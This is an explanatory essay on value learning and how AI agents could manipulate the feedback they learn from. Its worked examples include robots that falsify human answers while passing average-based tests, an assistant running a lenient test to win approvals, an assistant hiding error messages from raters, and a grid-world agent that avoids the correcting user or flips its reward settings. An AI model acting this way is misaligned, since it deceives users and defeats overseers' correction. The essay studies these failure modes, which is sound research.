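In the original Cake or Death problem, the agent chooses between one cake and three deaths. In this example, the right reward function is the one people would have named if nobody had interfered with them.

| Action | Expected probability of the cake function | Score by the agent's own count | Score by the answers people would have given |
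|---|---|---|---|
| Don't ask | ½ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ask | ½ | 2 | 2 |
| Randomise the answer | ½ | 2 | 1 |
| Reverse the answer | ½ | 2 | 0 |

All four actions pass the test. The agent scores itself exactly as highly for using either robot as for asking an honest question, because it counts any definite answer as worth 2, regardless of its source. If it were scored by the answers people would have given, it would do better to stay silent than to use either robot.

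An agent may build the randomising robot because real answers can be harder to get than fake ones. If the agent loses 0.5 points by persuading people to reply and 0.1 by building the robot, asking is worth 1.5 and the robot is worth 1.9. Everitt and Hutter argued that an agent with nothing to gain from tampering with its sensors might not bother, but here the agent gains 0.4 points by choosing the robot. The law for values removes the agent's reason to prefer one answer over another without giving it a reason to care whether the answer is genuine.

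A robot that reverses every answer, or replaces it with a fair coin toss, passes the test only when the agent thinks both answers are equally likely. Suppose the agent is instead 70% sure that people would say "cake". It will hear "cake" with probability 0.3 if the robot reverses every answer and 0.5 if the robot tosses a coin, so the test catches both. But a robot that makes people say "cake" 70% of the time, whatever they think, still passes, even though the agent hears the wrong answer with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

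More generally, let p be the probability that a person would say "cake". Suppose a robot turns a share a of the "cake" answers into "death" and a share b of the "death" answers into "cake". The average stays the same if

p × a = (1 − p) × b

To pass a test based on averages, manipulation has to flip as many answers in one direction as in the other. If 70% of people would answer "cake" and 30% "death", a robot could flip all of the "death" answers and three in seven of the "cake" answers. Then 60% of people would say the opposite of what they would have said, but the robot would still hear "cake" 70% of the time.

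The largest share of answers that an agent can falsify in this way is twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the probability it assigns to one of the two answers. That share is 2% when the agent is 99% sure of the answer and 100% when it considers both equally likely. The test therefore limits falsification most when the agent hardly needs to ask, and doesn't limit it at all when the agent has no idea what people want.

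### Swapping goals before a coin toss

The robots give the agent a definite answer, but it could have got one by asking. Armstrong and colleagues describe a case where an agent gains from the reversal itself. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays in a chess game. On heads, the agent plays white and gets 1 point if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets 1 point if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the sides.

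The agent has a ½ chance of ending up with the "white wins" goal whether or not it makes the swap, so this learning process is unriggable, meaning that no policy changes the reward function the agent expects to learn. But after the swap the agent always earns its point by losing, and losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. If the agent would win 60% of the games it tried to win, with no draws, the swap raises its expected score from 0.6 to almost 1.

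In Everitt and Hutter's one-step model, the agent gained nothing by reversing the signal at even odds. The chess player does gain, because it learns its goal while it still has a game to play and the swap ensures that this goal is the easy one for its side, which can't be seen in the average over both sides.

The same thing could happen with ordinary feedback. Suppose someone wants a warm house on cold days and a cool house on hot days, and there are equally many of each. If an assistant could get the person to ask for a cool house on cold days and a warm house on hot days, it would still receive requests for warmth on half of all days, but it would never have to turn on the heating or cooling.

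### Asking the nearer parent

Armstrong and colleagues' grid experiments include a version closer to how a system would normally collect feedback than either example so far. The child again asks a parent about a career, but now all four combinations of answers are equally likely, which makes the process unriggable.

The agent learned to ask the father, who is nearer, and do what he said. By the agent's own scoring, this earns 9.7 points if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", an average of 5.2. The comparison agent, which treated the mother's answer as correct, walked the extra distance and averaged 5.0.

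The researchers then scored the first agent by what the mother would have said:

| Parents' answers | Probability | Score by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" | ¼ | 9.7 |
| Both "doctor" | ¼ | 0.7 |
| They disagree | ½ | −0.3 |

The average is 2.45. The agent saved itself 0.2 points of walking and lost 2.55 points by the standard the researchers had chosen.

The mother's answer was chosen as the standard, though. If the father's had been the standard, the agent would have done nothing wrong, and the mother's would have been misleading. When the parents disagree, the learning process doesn't determine which career is right until the child picks a parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process influenceable, because the agent's choices help determine which reward function is correct.

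The mildest way for a system to steer an answer is to choose whom to ask. For example, it could send its questions to whichever reviewer replies fastest. If fast reviewers approve as often as careful ones but approve different things, the approval rate will be the same.

### A judge who updates perfectly

The law also applies to people's beliefs, so an auditor could look at those instead of the system's. But a persuader can be very successful without moving people's beliefs in any predictable direction.

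The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but has to report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

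With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With one that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30%. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent:

- probability of a guilty result: 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6
- probability of guilt after a guilty result: 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5
- probability of guilt after an innocent result: 0
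- average: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. Nobody has lied, and the judge's average belief hasn't changed. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader can produce any set of beliefs whose average equals the prior. Rational updating places no other limit on persuasion, so a test of the judge's average belief will never detect such a persuader.

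The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts whenever belief in guilt is at least 0.5. Belief above 0.5 doesn't help the prosecutor, and neither does suspicion of a defendant the judge will acquit. The prosecutor shifts that belief to cases where it changes the verdict.

### From verdicts to approval ratings

A thumbs-up button also has a threshold. Suppose a coding assistant writes programs that work 30% of the time. The user can't check the programs, but approves any that they think are at least 50% likely to work. The assistant chooses which test to run and reports the result honestly, and the user knows how strict the test is.

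| Test | User's average belief that a program works | Approvals per 100 programs | Working programs among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches every fault | 0.3 | 30 | 30 |
| Passes every working program and three in seven broken ones | 0.3 | 60 | 30 |

Training on these approvals would reward the lenient test twice as much as the strict one. Half the approved programs would be broken, so approval would also be a worse guide to what the user wants than under the strict test.

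The lenient test leaves the user as well off as having no test. Without a test, the user rejects every program and is right about the 70 broken ones. With the lenient test, the user correctly rejects 40 programs and correctly approves 30, which is again 70 right. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a larger version, in which an AI knows the answers to several yes-or-no questions and wants the user to guess "yes" as often as possible. They prove that if the AI persuades as effectively as it can, the user does at most 1.5 times as well as by guessing from the prior. If the questions are independent, the user does no better than that guess.

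Designers could remove the lenient test's advantage by asking users for a probability instead of a thumbs-up. A perfectly rational user's ratings would then average 0.3 with any of the three tests. An auditor could instead apply Armstrong's test to a system that treats each approval as final. The expected approval rate is 0, 0.3 or 0.6 depending on the test the assistant runs, so the process fails Armstrong's test. But it would also fail if the assistant could choose only between no test and the strict one, even though the user would want it to run the strict one.

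Tadepalli (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion?*, asked whether the economists' model could help with learning from persuasive AI. One reader replied that designers, unlike the judge, choose what the persuader is rewarded for, so they can penalise it heavily for withholding anything. The reader thought it would be harder to make the system tell the truth, which the model assumes it does. This seems right about the model, but the penalty works only if designers can tell that the system is withholding something. Another reader pointed out that an AI might be able to stop the judge from updating rationally.

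### When the listener doesn't know the strategy

The judge and the user in these examples know exactly how the persuader chooses its evidence, but few users of an AI system know anything like that much. If the user mistakes the lenient test for the strict one, every pass raises the user's belief to 1, and the average belief becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, twice the prior. The assistant could even raise both the average belief and the approval rate to 100% by running a test that every program passes.

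A user's ignorance gives the assistant more to gain from manipulation, but it also makes the manipulation visible to an auditor who knows how many of the programs work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar contrast for raters who see only part of what a system does. If raters knew the system's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, their estimates of its performance would be right on average, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

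The main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. A rater who sees no error can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If the rater isn't suspicious enough, training teaches the assistant to hide its errors. In simulations, the amount of suspicion needed to stop this matched the theoretical prediction.

But a listener's mistakes needn't pull the average in one direction. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, consider a listener who treats reports as independent when someone has coordinated them. Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and the listener receives ten reports, each of which is right 60% of the time. The sender arranges them like this:

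| Statement | With probability ⅓ | With probability ⅔ |
|---|---|---|
| True | All ten reports say "true" | Four say "true", six say "false" |
| False | All ten reports say "false" | Six say "true", four say "false" |

Each report is still right 60% of the time, since ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0.4 = 0.6. But two thirds of the time, the sender misleads the listener by showing a majority of wrong reports. The listener then lowers the probability of a true statement to about 0.31 or raises the probability of a false one to about 0.69. Because the two cases are symmetric, the listener's average belief stays at exactly ½.

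Anyone who knew the pattern could always work out the truth, because four reports of "true" appear only when the statement is true. With enough reports, the sender can almost always mislead the listener. Levy and colleagues describe this as a worst case, in which the sender can coordinate everything and the listener suspects nothing. It is still relevant to systems that can show people many reviews, sources or opinions, each of which would pass a check on its own.

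### How people discount persuaders

People aren't always this trusting. In *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) tested how people treat evidence from someone with an obvious agenda. In their game, two contestants can see five sticks that are hidden from a judge, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant wants the judge to decide that the sticks' average length is more than five inches, and the other wants the opposite. Each can show the judge one stick.

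The 723 participants first said which stick from an example set they expected a contestant to show. They then acted as the judge, saw one stick and gave their opinion on a 100-point scale, where 50 was neutral. Barnett and colleagues were most interested in weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "long". At face value, this stick slightly favours "long", but if the contestant would have shown the longest stick available, the other four can't be longer than six inches.

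About two thirds of participants had expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. Weak evidence moved this group's average opinion against the contestant's side, to 34.7. The remaining third had expected something weaker, and the evidence hardly moved their average, which was 50.1.

This is encouraging because many people took the contestant's motives into account without training. But the experimenters had told them what each contestant wanted. Barnett and colleagues note that if listeners are unsure about a speaker's agenda, the speaker may avoid the strongest arguments to seem neutral. The experimenters also didn't assign people to the two groups, so the groups might have differed in attention or motivation as well as expectations.

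Discounting can also cause false alarms. Suppose an assistant that isn't trying to persuade anyone mentions the first relevant fact it finds, and that fact is weak evidence for a product. A suspicious user may conclude that nothing better can be said for the product and think less of it. If this happens regularly, an auditor will see users' beliefs move in a predictable direction and may flag the assistant as manipulative.

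### Looking at each case separately

Armstrong's conditional rule applies the law to each case separately. He introduced it to deal with statements that mix facts and values, but it also detects the manipulation in the examples of the robots, the chess player and the child.

*Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* states the rule in a form that suits these examples. For a combined statement such as "R is correct and h is true", where h is a fact the agent's action doesn't affect, the agent's expected later probability must be the same for every action. This version doesn't wrongly flag an agent for staying silent and never finding out whether h is true.

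Let h be "this person would say 'cake' if nobody interfered", and suppose the odds are even. After an honest question, the agent gives "cake is right and h is true" a probability of 1 in half of cases and 0 in the rest, so the average is ½. With the randomising robot, the agent also hears "cake" half the time, but it then gives h a probability of only ½. The average is therefore ½ × ½ = ¼ instead of ½, so the rule catches the robot.

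| Manipulation | Combined statement | Average without it | Average with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, even odds | Cake is right and the person would say "cake" | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Random answers, 70–30 | Cake is right and the person would say "cake" | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Reversed answers, even odds | Cake is right and the person would say "cake" | 0.5 | 0 |
| Swapped chess goals | The goal is for white to win and the coin lands heads | 0.5 | 0 |
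| Asking the nearer parent | Banking is right and the mother would say "banker" | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last result depends on what we take the fact to be. If it is what the father would say, the numbers are reversed, and asking the mother looks like the manipulation. The rule shows that the two choices conflict, but not which parent the child should trust.

Applying the rule to the judge's beliefs doesn't detect the prosecutor's manipulation either. The judge updates correctly on true evidence, so those beliefs satisfy the law for every combined statement as well as on average.

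Armstrong wrote that he felt the rule was sufficient, but that he had felt the same about the plain version, so his intuition was "probably not reliable". A more practical problem is that the rule detects only manipulation that the chosen facts reveal. The coin in the chess example is easy to include because everyone can see how it lands. In the robot and parent examples, the fact is what somebody would have said under other circumstances, and nobody can go back and ask a person whom a robot has already rewired.

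Statisticians face this problem whenever they want to know how many people a change has harmed. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website where the click rate is 50% for both version A and version B. The change from A to B may have affected nobody, or it may have made every clicker stop clicking and everyone else start, as the reversing robot would. If each person's two responses are independent, like the randomising robot's answers, the change makes a quarter of users stop clicking and a quarter start. All three cases produce the same click rates, so collecting more of the same data won't distinguish them.

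Kallus proves that the share harmed can generally be narrowed only to a range. For example, if 70% of answers are "cake" both with and without the system, the system could have switched anywhere from 0 to 30% of all answers from "cake" to "death". *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) also gives a range for the share harmed.

Fewer kinds of manipulation pass when the auditor knows more about the respondents. Suppose half the respondents are bakers, who would all say "cake", and 40% of the others would too, for an overall rate of 70%. If a robot makes everybody say "cake" with probability 0.7, the overall rate stays the same, but 30% of bakers now say "death". An auditor who knew how bakers normally answer would notice at once.

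A more careful robot could match the normal rate in each group. It could not change the bakers' answers, but it could still reverse up to 80% of the others. That is 40% of all answers, compared with a limit of 60% without the information about bakers. Auditors can keep dividing people into smaller groups, but they need uninfluenced answers from each group. Even then, they can rule out every hidden reversal only in groups where everyone would have given the same answer.

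The reversing robot has to predict what each person will say before it can make them say the opposite. An auditor who could read those predictions would have the missing fact needed to run the conditional test. The randomising robot doesn't need to predict what people will say, so the auditor may have no predictions to read.

Someone still has to decide what counts as leaving a person alone. Armstrong's list includes asking casually and asking emphatically, neither of which seems manipulative. Suppose, though, that asking emphatically makes some people change their answer from "cake" to "death" and equally many change from "death" to "cake". The averages would match even though individual answers differ, and it isn't clear which tone reveals what people would have said "otherwise".

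## Does treating human values as fixed facts close the gap?

The robot that reverses people's answers, the chess player that swaps its goals and the child who asks the nearer parent all pass a test based on averages, because none of them can push the average in a particular direction. But their actions still help determine which reward function they end up with. Armstrong and colleagues rule this out with a stronger property called uninfluenceability. A learning process is uninfluenceable if it amounts to learning facts about the environment that determine the reward function regardless of what the agent does.

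### Learning a fact

In an ordinary learning process, the causes form a single chain:

policy → record of actions and observations → reward function

The agent's policy is therefore one of the causes of its reward function. In an uninfluenceable process there are two separate chains:

- environment → reward function
- environment and policy → record

The record is now only evidence about the environment, as a thermometer reading is evidence about a room's temperature. Holding a match to the thermometer changes the reading but doesn't warm the room. The environment includes people and how they would respond to anything the agent might do, so what the mother would say if asked is a fact about the environment even if nobody asks her.

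To write this down, let η be a rule that gives each reward function a probability in each environment, P(R | η, μ). The agent can't see which environment it is in, so it updates its prior ξ on the complete record h_n and takes an average:

P(R | h_n, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h_n, ξ)

The learning process ρ is uninfluenceable for ξ if some η makes this equation true for every reward function and every complete record. The first factor contains all the assumptions about values, and the second is ordinary Bayesian belief about the world.

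Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The agent's policy affects the record but not which environment the agent is in, so conservation of expected evidence applies to its beliefs about the environment. Whatever policy it follows from a history h_m, its expected later belief in each environment equals its present belief, P(μ | h_m, ξ). The expected probability of R is therefore

Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h_m, ξ)

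and the policy doesn't appear in it.

The example of the child and its parents shows why the converse fails. If the child is sure that the parents agree, there are only two environments, and η can make banking correct in one and medicine correct in the other. Asking either parent reveals which environment the child is in, so the process is uninfluenceable.

Now suppose all four combinations of answers are equally likely. The process is unriggable, because each parent says "banker" with probability ½. But consider the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor":

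- If the mother says "banker", the child becomes certain of the banker function. This environment is still possible, so η must give banking probability 1 in it.
- If the father says "doctor", the child becomes certain of the doctor function. This environment is still possible, so η must give banking probability 0 in it.

No η can do both, so the process is influenceable.

### Rewriting a process so that it passes

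The gap between the two properties is narrower than this example suggests. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every complete record, so an agent that maximises expected reward has the same best policies under both. The uninfluenceable process may need a larger set of environments, but including every deterministic environment, in which a given sequence of actions always leads to the same observations, is always enough. There are usually far more of these than records. With two actions, two observations and two turns, there are 64 deterministic environments and 16 complete records, which leaves a lot of freedom in choosing η.

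For the child, the original four environments are enough. As before, R_B gives every record 10 points and R_D gives every record 1.

| What the parents would say | Reward function in the new process | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D | 14.5 |
| Both "doctor" | 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B | −3.5 |
| They disagree | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | 5.5 |

If the child asks either parent and hears "banker", the parents are equally likely to agree on banking or to disagree. The average is

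½ × (3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D) + ½ × (1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D) = R_B

In points, that is (14.5 + 5.5) / 2 = 10. Hearing "doctor" gives (−3.5 + 5.5) / 2 = 1, as it should.

The child is now learning a real fact, which is how many of its parents favour banking. But neither parent recommended one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. The child's behaviour is also unchanged. On the grid, it would still ask the father because he is nearer, and would still average 2.45 when scored by the mother's answer.

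The same method works for the chess player. In the original story, the coin lands the same way whether or not the agent swaps its goals. Heads would have to make "white wins" the right goal if the agent leaves the goals alone and the wrong one if it swaps them, so no η works. An η does exist once we add environments in which swapping the goals changes how the coin lands, and treat all four combinations as equally likely. If W is the "white wins" function and N is its opposite, the correct function is 3/2 W − 1/2 N when the coin would land heads without the swap and tails with it. It is 3/2 N − 1/2 W when the coin would do the reverse, and an even mixture of W and N when the swap makes no difference. For an agent that leaves the goals alone and sees heads, these functions average to W, and the other three cases also average to the right goal.

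The process now counts as uninfluenceable, but the agent still swaps its goals and loses on purpose. *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that the theorem may need "impossible" environments, and a coin that responds to a change of goals looks like one. The protection this property gives therefore depends on which environments the designer allows. Allowing any environment that fits the observations gives little more protection than the test of averages.

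An earlier post, *uninfluenceable agents*, uses a stricter definition. It allows only new descriptions of the world that are "counterfactually equivalent" to the old one, which roughly means that they agree with it about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In its example, an agent can either wait for a person to confirm which of two reward functions is right or pick one at random itself, and its choice doesn't change how likely each function is. If the agent treats the result as final in both cases, the process is unriggable, but no permitted description makes it uninfluenceable.

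### The ghost and the diary

Learning more about people can make an unriggable but influenceable process riggable, as it did when the child overheard what the mother was going to say. Finding her diary would have the same effect, even if it only raised the chance of her saying "banker" to 90%.

In a variant of the story, a ghost has its own opinion about the child's career. Once the child has chosen a parent, the ghost possesses that parent and answers for them. There are two environments, one for each opinion the ghost might hold, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, every record has the same probability as in the original story, so nobody could tell from the answers alone which story is true.

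The difference appears when the child finds the ghost's diary. If the diary makes "banker" 90% likely to be the answer, that probability is the same whichever parent the child asks, because both would give the ghost's opinion. The same would be true without a ghost if the parents had settled on a career beforehand.

Designers can therefore check for this with little effort by giving the agent true information about one respondent at a time and seeing whether the averages still match. If the averages no longer match, the earlier match was a coincidence. If they still match, it may yet be a coincidence, because the designers may not have found the information that would separate them. A system that talks to the same people every day will learn a great deal about them, so I expect most coincidences of this kind not to last.

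### What the designers would have written

The original instruction let an agent write its own reward function and put it in the envelope. Armstrong and colleagues change the instruction so that the agent must maximise the function that would have been there if its designers had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but it can't learn from that note what would otherwise have been there.

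The same repair works on any learning process:

1. Choose a default policy π, which the agent doesn't have to follow.
2. For each environment, work out which records the default policy would have produced.
3. Apply the original learning process to those records.

As a formula, this is

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(h_n | π, μ) × P(R | h_n, ρ)

where the sum runs over complete records. The result depends on the environment and the default policy but not on what the agent actually does, so the new process is uninfluenceable. The comparison agent in the grid experiments worked this way, with walking to the mother as its default.

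An agent repaired like this gains nothing by rewiring people to say the opposite of what they think, but the repair doesn't protect people from being rewired. The agent knows the answers are reversed and can correct for that, so it still learns what people think and loses only the cost of the robot.

It also requires a model of something nobody will observe, because once the designers switch the agent on, the other envelope never exists. The agent's prior has to connect what it can see, such as notes the designers wrote beforehand, to what they would have written if they hadn't switched it on. If that connection is wrong, the agent will pursue the wrong function even though it has no incentive to manipulate anyone.

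The designers also have to choose the default. If the heating assistant's default is to do nothing, a user who never hears the price would keep asking for 23 degrees, so the assistant must provide 23, even if the user has since heard the price and wants 20. If the default is to mention the price, the assistant must provide 20. Carroll and colleagues identify a similar drawback in judging a system by the preferences people would have had without it, since this gives up on helping them improve on those preferences.

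Armstrong and colleagues also describe a purely algebraic repair, which adds a correction to whatever the agent learns so that the averages match. Suppose staying silent leaves an agent with the cake function, while asking leads to the cake or death function with equal probability. With silence as the default, a corrected agent that hears "cake" gets 3/2 of the cake function minus 1/2 of the death function, and one that hears "death" gets an even mixture of the two. These average to the cake function, so the process is unriggable, but the agent no longer follows the human's answer in either case.

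### Would a normal Bayesian agent have the incentive at all?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. In the cooperative version, also called an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. Armstrong (2016) argues in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that these methods leave the model of the person so vague that an assistant could make people confirm whichever function is easiest to maximise.

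Paul Christiano, later first author on the paper about the robot's backflip, disagreed in the comments. In a normal Bayesian model, people's values cause what they say, and the assistant's later actions can't change those values, so its beliefs about them are a martingale. Christiano argued that even a bad model wouldn't create an incentive to coerce people. If the assistant takes a coerced answer as evidence, it must have failed to recognise its own effect on the answer, so it has no reason to coerce anyone. He could not construct a Bayesian agent that behaved as Armstrong feared.

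Jessica Taylor made the same point with a numerical example. An assistant estimates a 40% chance that someone likes heroin, which would make giving it worth 5 points, and a 60% chance that they dislike it, which would make it worth −5. It assumes that people report their tastes correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had heroin. The expected value of giving heroin is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1, so the assistant doesn't give it. It also wrongly predicts that someone given heroin would probably say they disliked it.

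Taylor then worked out what kind of agent would have the problem. It would use one model to predict what people say and another to interpret it. Suppose the first model correctly predicts that anyone given heroin will say they like it, while the second still treats this as an 80% reliable report:

- probability of hearing "I like it" under the second model: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44
- probability that the person likes heroin, given that answer: 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73
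- value of giving heroin: 0.73 × 5 + 0.27 × (−5) ≈ 2.3

This agent administers the heroin. Taylor knew of nobody who had advocated such a design for learning human values, and Christiano called it "quite weird". But the agent that Everitt and Hutter described the same year also predicts its feedback with one set of probabilities and interprets it with another. Their test would stop Taylor's agent, because one of its models gives the answer a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0.44.

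Armstrong replied that he had in mind a different agent, one that assumes people are perfectly rational. If it predicts that someone forced to take heroin will then take more, it concludes that people like heroin when somebody forces it on them. If someone says at gunpoint that they are maximally happy, a sensible model would infer that they are lying, but this agent concludes that they enjoy being threatened.

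That reasoning is consistent with the law for values. The agent expected the person to want more heroin, so seeing it happen doesn't change its beliefs, and its learning process can be uninfluenceable. Christiano therefore seems right that a consistent Bayesian agent with fixed values in its model has no incentive to steer what it learns. But Armstrong is right that the agent may still force heroin on people because it has misunderstood what they want.

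Armstrong added that he hadn't seen "a decent Bayesian approach proposed". Christiano partly agreed. He doubted that anyone could build a good enough model of how behaviour relates to preferences, but thought this was a different criticism from the one in the post. More data may not help because, as Taylor pointed out, someone who likes apples and someone who irrationally acts as if they do would behave identically.

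Training language models on ratings resembles Taylor's two-model agent more than either side of the exchange might suggest, because the reward model treats people's choices as reports of what they want, even when a response has flattered or misled them.

### Were the values there at the start?

Research on assistance games still assumes that the assistant can't change what people want. *AssistanceZero* (2025) draws the person's goal at random at the start from about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, compared with around ten or fewer in earlier experiments. Handling that many goals is a computational advance, but it doesn't make the model of the person more accurate. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preferences differ from round to round, but fixes the whole sequence before the first round.

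Commenters on *uninfluenceable agents* disagreed about whether it is realistic to treat human values as fixed facts. One described a pessimistic view on which people construct their deepest values by reflecting over time, so there is no complete set of values for a system to discover at the start. Another replied that the values are already implicit in how a person's brain works, and asked why the person would otherwise care how the reflection turned out.

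The first commenter then separated narrow values, such as having a nice time now, from ambitious ones about how the universe should be in the long run. Narrow values might well exist before a person reflects, but ambitious ones come at the end of reflection, so it is a mistake to model them as causes of the person's present behaviour. This distinction seems useful to me only up to a point, because many ordinary requests fall between the two.

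Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. An assistant that treats her first request as the fixed fact about what she values will refuse, while one that treats her latest request that way has a reason to talk her out of her diet.

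Optimising for a person's initial values doesn't even guarantee that the assistant won't change them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him, but he would hate being a poet and would rate each further step of that life at −10. An assistant that maximises his original preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there. It has no incentive to change his preferences, but it does so as a side effect of satisfying the original ones.

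### Learning the wrong fact

Even when there is a fixed fact to learn, it may not be the one the designers had in mind. In the two-guard example from *Learning and manipulating learning*, suppose the agent asks one guard at random and hears "cake". Either this guard is truthful and people prefer cake, or this guard is lying and people prefer death. The agent has learned something real, because the answer rules out half the possibilities.

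But the agent has learned nothing about what people prefer. A guard picked at random says "cake" half the time whatever people prefer, so the answer doesn't change the odds. The agent still gives the cake function probability 1. For the process to be uninfluenceable, something outside the agent's control, such as an earlier coin toss, also has to pick the guard. If the agent picks, it is like a child choosing which parent to ask when the parents always disagree.

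An assistant can also learn the right fact by objectionable means. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, describe a woman choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about the brand of ordinary processor. The assistant will later have to choose between the two types for her. If both machines have ordinary processors, her choice reveals only which brand she likes. The assistant's best policy is to make one look like a graphics machine, so that her choice reveals which type she prefers.

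Her values are fixed and the assistant shares them. Her choice also becomes a better guide to what she wants, so this isn't manipulation under the working definition, even though she was misled about her options. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant doesn't need to mislead her if the two can freely tell each other what they know. They add that asking about every decision would be cumbersome, and that is presumably when an assistant would have the most incentive to mislead her.

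Koen Holtman, who wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), raises the simplest objection to uninfluenceability in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*. He imagines a reward function that measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles, and a learning process that gives this function probability 1 after every possible record. No action can change that probability, so the process is unriggable. It is also uninfluenceable, since η can assign the smile function to every environment. But the agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes people smile.

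This agent isn't manipulating its feedback, because it has stopped learning from any, but that doesn't help the teacher much. The property is also easy to satisfy without improving the agent's behavior. Designers who wanted a passing result could replace a riggable agent with one that behaves identically but has a single fixed reward function from the start.

Holtman also warns about agents whose priors rule out influence that is possible. One example is Taylor's first assistant, which withholds heroin while wrongly predicting what people would say after taking it. Such an agent may behave well while its mistake lasts, but its designers can't rely on the mistake if they also want it to predict people accurately. Holtman suggests adding constraints, using causal models that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

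## Can manipulation be recognised by how an answer was caused?

A test of averages can miss an agent that scrambles people's answers, and uninfluenceability doesn't stop an agent from drugging its teacher. The main alternative is to trace the causal route by which a system affected someone's answer and check whether the system stood to gain by that route.

### Drawing the route

Researchers draw these routes in a causal influence diagram, a set of labelled points joined by arrows that never form a loop. A square marks a decision the agent makes, a diamond marks the score it tries to maximise, and a circle marks anything else that matters. An arrow means one thing may directly affect another. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

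For the heating assistant, one route to a high score runs through the user:

action → state of mind → answer → learned reward function → score

Another runs through the house:

action → room temperature → score

The designers want the assistant to earn its score through the room temperature. The diagram also distinguishes kinds of steering that a count of answers would combine. Flattery works through the user's state of mind. A bribe needn't change the user's mind, so the diagram needs an extra arrow straight from the action to the answer. If the assistant edits its stored reward function, the diagram needs an arrow from the action to that function. But mentioning the true price of heating also works through the user's state of mind, so the arrows alone can't distinguish it from flattery.

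### When a system stands to gain

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define what it means for an agent to have a reason to control something. Take a variable X, such as the user's mood, and work out the agent's expected score under its best policy. Then work it out again with X set to the value it would have had after some other decision d, leaving everything else alone. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

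E[score with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[score]

Suppose a recommender system can show a plain post or an inflammatory one. A calm user clicks on the plain post with probability 0.4 and on the inflammatory one with probability 0.3. But the inflammatory post makes the user angry, and an angry user clicks on it with probability 0.6. The recommender therefore shows the inflammatory post. If we keep that post but hold the user's mood at calm, as the plain post would have left it, the probability of a click falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so the recommender has an incentive to control the user's mood.

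Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to the score. If there is no such chain, no choice of numbers can create the incentive, so the diagram alone can rule it out. A chain means that some numbers would create the incentive, but the real ones may not, and the diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive would be.

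Their remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes. Making the user angry would no longer raise the score, but finding posts the user likes still would. The remedy fails if developers fit the model to people whom earlier posts had already angered, because the model would then reward inflammatory posts.

### Tampering with feedback

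Feedback tampering means interfering with the human feedback that trains or updates a system's reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, revised 2021) analyses it with a small grid world in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One setting determines whether each rock earns +1 or −1 point, and another does the same for diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the settings start out rewarding rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also avoid that square, or step on others that flip the settings.

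The best policy depends on how the agent plans:

| What the agent tries to maximise | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward it will receive | Set both settings to +1 and collect rocks and diamonds |
| Its present reward function, knowing that a correction would change its later behaviour | Avoid the user and gather rocks |
| Its present reward function, planning as if its later behaviour would never change | Leave the settings alone, don't avoid the user, and gather diamonds once corrected |
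| What the user really wants, which it has to learn | Visit the user as soon as possible, then gather diamonds |
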